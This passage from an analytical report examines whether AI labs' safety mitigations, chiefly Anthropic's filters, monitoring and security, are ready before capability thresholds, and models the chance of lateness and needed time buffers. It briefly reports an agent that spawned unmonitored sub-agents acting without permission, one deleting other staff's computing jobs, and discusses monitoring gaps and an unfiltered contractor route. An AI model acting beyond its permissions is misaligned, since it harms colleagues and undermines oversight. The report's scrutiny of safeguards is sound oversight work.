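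To look for damage, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent in the period.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

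That is fairly reassuring about the 50,000 contractors, though the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous. It is much less reassuring about how well Anthropic knows its own defences. The company wrote that the discovery "leads us to believe that there is an increased likelihood" of similar problems it hasn't found. It also revised its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the feedback platforms, raising the rating from very low to low.

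Tests of the filters' strength were unlikely to catch this. Bug bounty hunters and hired attackers try to trick a filter that is running, and even if they all failed, another route to the model could have no filter. Mowshowitz remarks that if somebody claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance they had bypassed them instead.

Anthropic had designed and tested the filters but had not switched them on for all the traffic they were supposed to cover. If we count from the release of Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, that part of the mitigation was 314 to 343 days late, depending on which day in April 2026 Anthropic closed the gap. Anyone recording outcomes in 2025 would have recorded ASL-3 as on time.

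A planner should therefore ask for a list of every way to access the model, including those that staff, contractors and testers use. The planner should also ask for evidence that someone recently sent a forbidden request through each one and that the filter blocked it.

### A reworded threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a second biological threshold, above the one for ASL-3. It concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, and attackers such as moderately funded teams with expert help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new definition of this threshold among the policy changes since the previous report in February.

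The definition used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to say that no model had reached the threshold.

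Anthropic's Roadmap, which still used the old wording in October, had promised that at that point the company would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. Anthropic arguably did much of the first part anyway by blocking almost all biology on Fable 5, but the new definition gives it a reason to put off the rest.

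One argument for the change is that "significantly help" is vague, since even a good search engine significantly helps a biologist. A model that can stand in for a missing expert is closer to what people fear. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at only one path to a weapon. He also accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because if they never could, they would have to start with weak ones.

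He objects to companies rewriting a threshold as their models approach it, because no one can then use the commitment to predict what the company will do. He expects companies to find a way to ignore a crossed threshold when it looks harmless, and to act on a danger that their rules technically don't cover. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about what to release and when. This discretion makes the written policies a poor guide to timing, even if the people applying them are sensible.

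### Automated research: a threshold reached early

Among Anthropic's capability thresholds, automated R&D allows the best comparison between forecast and events. The Roadmap called it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic expected to have finished most of its goals by then. It declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026.

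A model can meet the AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy in two ways, one of which is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and the tasks were too easy to measure the upper limit of its abilities. But METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

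By August, Anthropic had a somewhat stronger system, Model 2, which it planned to use only internally. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to find the root cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview diagnosed reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

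The other way to meet the threshold is through the overall pace of progress. According to Zinner, Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Researchers who get twice as much done don't automatically double the pace, because they may still have to wait for computing power or the results of long experiments.

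### Had Anthropic already crossed it by July?

In its August report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR read an unredacted version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

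The disagreement is over a very small difference. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic was less certain in the private report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

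"Plausible" is also weaker than "likely". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying in November, after METR had studied more recent data, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She was writing about the autumn, so her view and the researchers' view about July could both be right.

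Outsiders have to take the date of the crossing largely on trust. METR published a broader assessment on the same day, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material, which is far better than no outside check.

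Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the report's February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### How the declaration came

Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold before it told anyone else. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to describe its risks in a filing, and Zinner traces the wording through successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

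Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone following only Anthropic's usual safety documents would have missed the declaration.

The decision rested on what Anthropic expected from future models. This is a sensible feature of the rule, because benchmarks measure existing models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research sped up months earlier. But the forecasts behind the decision are redacted, and Anthropic hasn't said which models it had in mind or when it expects them.

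### What was ready in November

Anthropic had still not met two of the goals it expected to meet by this point, automated investigation of attacks and central monitoring of AI development. Both were due on 1 January 2027. It had also retired its alignment goal after meeting only part of it. A broad set of security improvements was due on 1 July, but Anthropic had not listed these among the goals it expected to meet by the time the threshold was reached.

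If the unfinished goals arrive exactly on their target dates, their lateness depends on when the clock started.

| Date the threshold was reached | Monitoring and investigations, due 1 January | Security improvements, due 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026, which METR thinks plausible | 170 days late | 351 days late |
| 10 November 2026, Anthropic's declaration | 52 days late | 233 days late |
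| 1 January 2027, the start of "early 2027" | On time | 181 days late |

The August report shows that monitoring still needed much work. Mowshowitz describes a system that checked many conversations between staff and models but only sampled others. For example, it checked a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might take an impactful action. After several rounds of automated filtering, staff read about 50 cases a week.

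In one incident, an employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents, which were also unmonitored and could act without asking permission. Staff noticed when one of them deleted a number of other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic said its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all activity on such clusters, but it was working on this. Its protection against theft of model weights also remained at ASL-3, which isn't meant to protect against attacks by states.

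Anthropic can fairly reply that the threshold is meant to be reached early. Its August report calls a doubling of the pace a potential early warning. The company most fears progress that feeds on itself until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold or greater increase in scale. If that is years away, a 52-day delay matters little.

But the warning is useful only if the mitigations are ready before the danger arrives, and the acceleration that triggered the warning also leaves less time to prepare them. Mowshowitz thinks finishing the list wouldn't be enough, because even complete monitoring and better security wouldn't deal with the concentration of power or with technology advancing faster than society can handle.

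Anthropic did not have to stop work because in February it had withdrawn its unconditional pledge to do so. In its filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. It halted general releases on 30 November, but this didn't make up for the unfinished mitigations, which mostly concern what models and staff do inside the company.

### How the cases sort

Some of the arrivals need more than one row, because different parts of the protection had different outcomes.

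| Threshold or safeguard | Outcome | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 filters on Anthropic's public products, May 2025 | Ready | Switched on with the release of Opus 4, as a precaution |
| ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Requirement changed | Some insiders excluded eight days before the release |
| ASL-3 filters on contractor traffic, May 2025 to April 2026 | Believed ready and not | Off for about eleven months |
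| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Ready | Five months' public warning |
| Google DeepMind, alerts in 2025 | Not yet due | Precautions added, but no critical level declared reached |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Released before ready, on The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI says the disputed safeguards weren't required |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Held until ready | About nine weeks, with a leak to contractors |
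| Anthropic, novel biological weapons, 2026 | Requirement changed | Models may have met the old wording |
| Anthropic, automated R&D, November 2026 | Reached before ready | Two of the expected goals still due on 1 January 2027 |

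## Calculating the chance that mitigations come late

Suppose a safety team plans to finish a mitigation in 12 months, and the company expects an AI model to reach the capability threshold in 15. Whether three months of slack is enough depends on how uncertain both dates are. A simple probability model can use the dates and their uncertainties to calculate the chance that the mitigation comes late.

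### The formula

The model treats both times as lognormal, which fits Little's findings on project durations at Landmark. For the threshold, this distribution is mostly a convenience, since it allows a very long wait but never a negative one. The model also assumes that the two times are independent.

It needs four numbers:

- *M* is the median time until someone has shown that the mitigation works.
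- *C* is the median time until a model reaches the capability threshold.
- *s* is the uncertainty about the mitigation, measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm of its completion time.
- *t* is the same measure of uncertainty for the threshold.

The logarithm of a lognormal time follows a bell curve, so the two logarithms have bell curves centred on ln *M* and ln *C*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The mitigation is late if its logarithm turns out larger than the threshold's. The difference between two independent bell-curve quantities also follows a bell curve. Its centre is ln *M* − ln *C*, which equals ln(*M*/*C*), and its standard deviation is √(*s*² + *t*²) because the variances add. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

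chance of lateness = Φ( ln(*M*/*C*) / √(*s*² + *t*²) )

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. It is 16% at −1, 50% at 0 and 84% at 1.

Only the ratio of *M* to *C* matters, so a 12-month plan with a 15-month deadline has the same risk of being late as a 12-week plan with a 15-week deadline. If the medians are equal, that risk is 50% however uncertain the dates are.

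### A 12-month plan

In the example, *M* is 12 months if the planner takes the team's plan at face value, and *C* is 15 months. Both spreads are 0.4, an assumed value. This implies an 80% chance that the threshold arrives between 9 and 25 months from now, and an 80% chance that the mitigation takes between 7 and 20 months.

ln(12/15) = −0.223

√(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.566

Φ(−0.223 / 0.566) = Φ(−0.39) = 35%

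So the mitigation has about a one in three chance of being late even if the team's plan is unbiased. To correct for optimism, the planner multiplies the 12 months by an overrun ratio from past projects. The last column of the table shows what happens if the threshold comes in half the expected time.

| Overrun ratio | Median completion | Late, threshold in 15 months | Late, threshold in 7.5 months |
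|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, the plan at face value | 12 months | 35% | 80% |
| 1.24, typical of public IT projects near budget | 14.9 months | 49% | 89% |
| 2, the average at Landmark | 24 months | 80% | 98% |

An ordinary overrun of 24% uses up nearly all the slack and makes lateness a coin toss.

The last row is slightly too pessimistic, because Landmark's figure is an average and the formula needs a median. If overruns are lognormal with a spread of 0.4 and an average of 2, their median is about 1.85, and the chance that mitigations come late with a 15-month threshold falls from 80% to 75%.

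The choice of spread matters less than the overrun ratio here. If the planner doubles *t* to 0.8, the three figures for a 15-month threshold become 40%, 50% and 70%. More uncertainty moves the chance of being late towards 50%, so the chance rises for a team with slack and falls for one that is already behind.

Replacing the lognormal with the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to the worst overruns would also make little difference to these figures, because a project that takes ten times as long as planned counts as late just like one that misses its deadline by a week. The power law does affect estimates of how long a company might have to wait.

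When research may fail, the calculation also has to include the chance of failure. If an alignment method has a 20% chance of never working, and otherwise has the second row's 49% chance of being late, the chance that it isn't ready at the threshold is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.49, or about 60%.

### When several mitigations are all needed

A threshold usually calls for several protections. Suppose it calls for four, each with a 12-month plan and an overrun ratio of 1.24, and the threshold will arrive at exactly month 15. Each protection then has a 51% chance of being ready on time. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.51⁴, or about 7%.

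That figure is too low for most real programmes, because the same engineers may work on two of the tasks, and a shortage of computing power could delay all four. The tasks must also be finished before the same threshold is reached. If it is reached later than expected, every task gets the extra time, so uncertainty about when that happens links their outcomes even when the work is unrelated.

| Correlation between the tasks' delays | All four ready, threshold fixed at month 15 | All four ready, threshold uncertain (*t* = 0.4) |
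|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect | 51% | 51% |

(The correlations are between the logarithms of the completion times.)

Even without knowing how closely the tasks are linked, a planner can put the chance of having the whole package on time between 7% and 51%, and probably nearer 20% or 30%. A status report that lists each task as "about 50% likely to be on time" would give executives a much more optimistic impression.

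### When the two dates move together

The capability date and the mitigation date can also depend on each other. A company-wide shortage of chips would delay both. But a company that moves engineers from safety to model training reaches the threshold sooner and finishes the mitigation later.

To allow for this, the planner replaces *s*² + *t*² with *s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*, where *r* is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times. At face value, the 12-month plan had a 35% chance of being late. A correlation of 0.5 lowers that to 29%, and one of −0.5 raises it to 37%.

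If the overrun ratio is 2, however, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of lateness from 80% to 88%. The mitigation is already expected to be late, and when the two dates move together, it is less likely to be ready in time by luck. Correlation helps a safety team only if the mitigation is expected to be ready before the threshold is reached.

### How fast the threshold is approaching

In the example, the chance that mitigations come late rises from 49% to 89% when the time to the threshold halves. In November 2026, METR published evidence that something like this had happened at Anthropic.

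METR examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

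When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The next table applies these speeds to a threshold that looked 15 months away at the old pace, with a mitigation at the 1.24 ratio. It assumes that reaching the threshold takes a fixed amount of progress.

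| Pace compared with the old trend | Threshold arrives after | Chance of lateness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 months | 49% |
| 1.3 | 11.5 months | 67% |
| 1.4 | 10.7 months | 72% |
| 1.9 | 7.9 months | 87% |
| 3.0 | 5 months | 97% |

Even with the cautious figures, the mitigation is more likely to be late than on time. But a planner should divide the 15-month forecast by the faster pace only if the forecast was based on the old trend, because a forecaster who made it in late 2026 may already have allowed for the speed-up.

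METR's figures also apply mainly to well-specified tasks with clear answers that benchmarks can score, and progress can be uneven across different kinds of task. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and found it in three of its four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on work under those conditions. AI systems may therefore approach a threshold for help with weapons at a different speed from one for automated research, so a company needs a separate *C* for each.

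### One jump or a continuing acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year. If the pace is now twice the old trend and doubles again over the next 12 months, a threshold that was 15 months away on the old trend arrives in 6.2 months, and the chance that mitigations come late is 94%.

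*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of comments by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a less alarming explanation for the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then kept improving at that rate. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, so their speed-up could be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to AI doing the research, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

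The public data fit this fairly well, but METR also relied on the redacted evidence. On either account, Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, so a planner's 15-month forecast based on the old trend is too long. The accounts differ about later thresholds. If AI is driving the acceleration, each new threshold will leave less time to prepare than the last.

Companies that watch only for full automation can miss the point at which AI greatly accelerates research. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that this would happen before AI could replace the researchers.

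### Pretraining loss

A second measurement, published by OpenAI, looks even more dramatic. It shows how well 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from OpenAI's own codebase. The measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the text that comes next. It describes a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

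In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Dividing the time to a threshold by seven, which would turn 15 months into two, would be a mistake because there is no known way to convert a fall in loss into an ability such as breaking into a computer network. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it leaves out everything models learn during reinforcement learning, such as solving science problems and writing code.

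OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, but two indexes of overall capability, ECI and MCI, have not broken from theirs, according to a METR research note reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

The steep fall may also have a mundane cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated improvements in one model around March 2026, just when the line bends. If so, the fall partly reflects that backlog and should flatten out. gw isn't certain of this but thinks anyone proposing a more exciting cause needs to rule it out first, which seems right. The loss data justify widening *t* and checking again in a few months,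 but they are a poor basis for a new *C*.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 15 months in the example would come from a forecast, and recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months.

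This is mildly encouraging for safety planning inside those companies, because a safety team that uses its chief executive's dates for *C* will probably err on the safe side.

Some of the misses were large. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. She gave a one in five chance that the figure would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated figure of 12 hours, though the uncertainty was very wide, from about 5 hours to 66. By early March, Cotra expected the figure to pass 100 hours by December, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

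The AI Futures Project's regular forecast revisions show how unstable *C* can be. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

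Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's later assessment implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

They were not alone in being surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

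The example's assumption about *t* has the same weakness. With a median of 15 months and a spread of 0.4, the chance that the threshold arrives within 7.5 months is about 4%. A planner who chose those numbers would have dismissed the case in which the mitigation is 89% likely to be late. A spread of 0.8 raises the chance of such an early arrival to 19%.

Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, a detailed scenario from the same forecasting group. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 75% of the expected pace, a threshold that looked 15 months away would take 20 months to reach, and the mitigation with the 1.24 ratio would be only 30% likely to be late.

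Greenblatt (2025) describes a similar disappointment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast AI progress in 2025, but by August the length of tasks that AI could handle was growing only about 50% faster than its historical rate.

The case for expecting every threshold to come early isn't conclusive. But if a threshold comes five months later than expected, the company has spent money on protection too soon, which is a less serious mistake than having protection ready too late.

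### Does AI speed up safety work as well?

The calculations above assume that AI shortens the time to reach the threshold but not the time to develop the mitigation. But a safety team has the same AI tools as everyone else. If AI halves both times, *M*/*C* stays the same, and so does the chance that the mitigation comes late. In the example, that chance would return to 49%, and any delay would be half as long.

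Some safety work could even gain more than capability research does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than a doubling of research labour:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
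2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so the requirement rises over time, perhaps to about ten times by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain. Building a misuse filter needs much less experimental computing than training a frontier model, so a tenfold gain in labour could speed up filter-building more than model training. The speed of Anthropic's automated jailbreak-finder is one sign of how large the gain could be.

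The tenfold figure is unreliable, however. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a spring survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt thought the true figure was closer to 1.6 times, and Todd estimated that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. METR had also found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

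The larger difficulty is the work that AI doesn't speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the point about programming: if other tasks are a strict bottleneck, there is a ceiling on what faster coding can add, however fast it becomes. (Others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind Kwa's wider argument.) For a mitigation, the new duration is

new duration = old duration × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

where *f* is the share of the schedule that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. The table applies this to the mitigation that would otherwise take 14.9 months, with the threshold 7.5 months away. The shares are illustrative.

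| Share of the schedule AI speeds up | Late if that share goes twice as fast | Late if it goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 49% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 72% | 44% |
| 20% | 85% | 81% |

A filter probably belongs near the top of the table, because most of the work is writing code, generating training data and running automated attacks. Security against state attackers belongs near the bottom. AI can design a shielded building quickly, but the concrete still has to set, and chip makers need years to add new security features. Background checks on new staff depend on other institutions, and people hired to watch for intruders have to finish their old jobs before they can start.

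Outside review falls somewhere in between. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. At double the old pace, Anthropic's models made about as much progress in that time as they once would have in 22 weeks. Reviewers can use AI to read documents and analyse data, as METR did for data analysis, but they also need time to conduct interviews, negotiate access and argue about the evidence. An eleven-week review would take up about a third of the 7.5 months in the example.

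Computing power is another constraint, since AI workers run on the same chips whether they build filters or better models. If a company gives most of its chips to capability research, AI workers speed up progress toward the threshold more than they speed up work on the mitigation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

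## How large a buffer would have to be

A company can leave room for delay with a time buffer or a capability buffer. A time buffer means planning to finish a mitigation before the company needs it. A capability buffer means acting when a model reaches a lower level of ability than the one the company considers dangerous. Time buffers have the longer record, because governments have been adding time and money to the plans of large projects for more than twenty years.

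### The Treasury's uplifts

HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists percentages, known as uplifts, that British officials add to a project's planned cost and duration when they have no better data. The uplifts come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of 50 large public projects.

| Type of project | Added to planned duration, upper | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 1% |
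| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 10% |

The upper figure is the average overrun, not the worst case, that the consultants found when they measured from the outline business case, a fairly early plan. Officials are supposed to start from this figure. The lower figure is what a well-run project should aim for by the time it awards the contract.

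AI safeguards belong in the last row, which covers software and "leading edge projects". The upper uplift of 54% extends a 12-month plan to 18.5 months, while the 24% overrun typical of public IT projects near budget extends it to 14.9 months. Part of the gap exists because 54% is an average and 24% is a median. If overruns are lognormal with a spread of 0.4, an average of 54% corresponds to a median of 42%.

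HM Treasury's current guidance, *The Green Book* (2026), requires officials to correct for optimism at the outset, using their own organisation's average forecasting error if they have one and the generic percentages if they don't. Few AI companies have finished enough safeguards to calculate their own average error. Anthropic's six completed Roadmap goals took an average of 1.5 times their planned duration, which is close to the Treasury's figure, but that average depends on a single project.

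The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) has more recent data on IT. The table applies these data to a 12-month plan, measuring from the final business case.

| IT projects | Time that was enough for half | Time that was enough for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,318 from around the world | 12 months | 19 months |
| 36 from the UK | 18 months | 29 months |

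The British sample is small, and it isn't clear why it looks so much worse. Until planners can explain the difference, they have a reason to allow for it.

### When an uplift can shrink

Officials may reduce an uplift as they deal with the causes of delay. HM Treasury gives the example of a specialist hospital that should take 28 months to build. The 39% uplift brings this to 38.9 months. The planners then choose experienced contractors, reuse a proven design, and deal with several other causes of past delays. These measures remove 23.8% of the uplift, which lowers it from 39% to 29.7% and the build time to 36.3 months.

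For equipment and development projects, Mott MacDonald attributed 20% of the delay to innovation, 20% to an inadequate business case and 19% to technology. Suppose a safety team removes all of the business-case share by writing a complete specification for its filter, including the test it must pass, and half of the innovation share by reusing much of an older filter.

remaining uplift = 54% × (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 37.8%

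The 12-month plan is now 16.5 months long. HM Treasury wants independent verification before anyone makes such a reduction, which seems especially important at a company that assesses its own progress.

More detailed planning does not by itself justify a smaller uplift. The Department for Transport compared estimates from three stages of planning. The median overrun was the same at every stage, which surprised its consultants, and only the worst overruns shrank as planning progressed. The consultants suspect that planners stay close to their first estimate even as they learn more about the project.

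### Whether the corrections worked

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared British projects from before and after the uplifts became mandatory in 2003. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The later group consisted of 39 transport projects, of which 62% stayed within budget, above the government's target of 50%. Planners of 68 similar projects in the United States used simulations instead, and 53% of those projects stayed within budget, below the target of 70%.

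This is good, though imperfect, evidence that uplifts make budgets more realistic. The earlier group included many kinds of project besides transport, and the later one left out cancelled or unfinished projects. Uplifts also only bring the estimate closer to the real cost, without making anything cheaper to build, but a safety team's managers need a realistic estimate.

Other evidence on cost is mostly favourable. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and describes several comparisons in which the method beat conventional estimates. It also mentions a study of Icelandic transport projects that found no clear reason to switch to the method, possibly because the existing forecasts were good. It notes that researchers still disagree about how much of the problem is bias and how much is ordinary error.

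There is much less evidence on time, because the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs during the period that Park studied. Norway's government buffers money more carefully than time. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), an agency gets a target budget that it has a 50% chance of meeting. Parliament approves a larger total, normally the amount that the project has an 85% chance of staying within, minus the value of some cuts the project could make if necessary. Outside consultants check the estimates. For the schedule, planners only have to describe the uncertainty.

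Concept's *State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025) reports that projects cost 4.8% less than their total budget on average, and that 74% stayed within it. But the 111 Norwegian projects in *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their budget and their deadline. A company shouldn't expect a generous safety budget to make up for a tight schedule, though these figures don't prove that a time reserve would have prevented the delays.

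### Adding a buffer to the corrected plan

An uplift brings the plan to a realistic median, and half of all projects will still take longer than that. The buffer comes on top. Its size follows from the formula for the chance of lateness, rearranged to give the ratio between the median time until the threshold and the median time to finish the mitigation:

required ratio = e^(*z* × √(*s*² + *t*²))

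Here *s* and *t* are again the uncertainties about the mitigation and the threshold, and *z* depends on the risk the company accepts. For a 10% chance of lateness, *z* is 1.28. With both spreads at 0.4, the ratio is

e^(1.28 × 0.566) = 2.06

and the 12-month plan with an overrun ratio of 1.24 needs

12 × 1.24 × 2.06 = 31 months

The team must therefore start about 31 months before the company expects a model to reach the threshold. If its plan proved right, the team would finish 19 months early. About three of those months correct for optimism, and the other 16 allow for uncertainty about the two dates.

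| Accepted chance of lateness | Both spreads 0.2 | Both spreads 0.4 | Threshold spread 0.8, mitigation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 19 months | 24 months | 32 months |
| 10% | 21 months | 31 months | 47 months |
| 5% | 24 months | 38 months | 65 months |
| 1% | 29 months | 55 months | 119 months |

A wider spread requires a much larger buffer if a company wants low risk. The last column may be the most realistic, given how far recent forecasts of AI progress have missed, so a 31-month buffer is probably too short.

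Planners can also count the same uncertainty twice. The formula should start from the median time for past projects, because the time that was enough for 80% of them already includes a buffer for the mitigation.

A package of several mitigations needs a longer buffer than a single mitigation. If a company wants at most a 10% chance that any part of a four-part package is late, it can allow each part a 2.5% chance of being late. This requires a buffer of 45 months, which is enough however the delays are linked. If the parts tend to be late together, the required buffer is between 31 and 45 months.

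For the slowest mitigations, the lead times are too long to plan around. RAND's illustrative figure of five years to achieve security against the most capable states grows to almost 13 years with the same overrun ratio and spreads. No AI company can forecast a threshold 13 years ahead, so a company can either start now and accept a high risk of being late, or prepare to stop.

A time buffer also shrinks if AI progress speeds up. Suppose a company starts work on mitigations 31 months before it expects to reach a threshold, and progress immediately doubles in speed. The threshold then arrives in about 15 months, and the chance that the mitigations are late rises from 10% to 48%.

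### Early-warning tests

With a capability buffer, a company sets an easier test that a model should pass some time before it becomes dangerous. When a model passes, the company starts finishing its protections, so it doesn't have to forecast when the threshold will arrive. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way.

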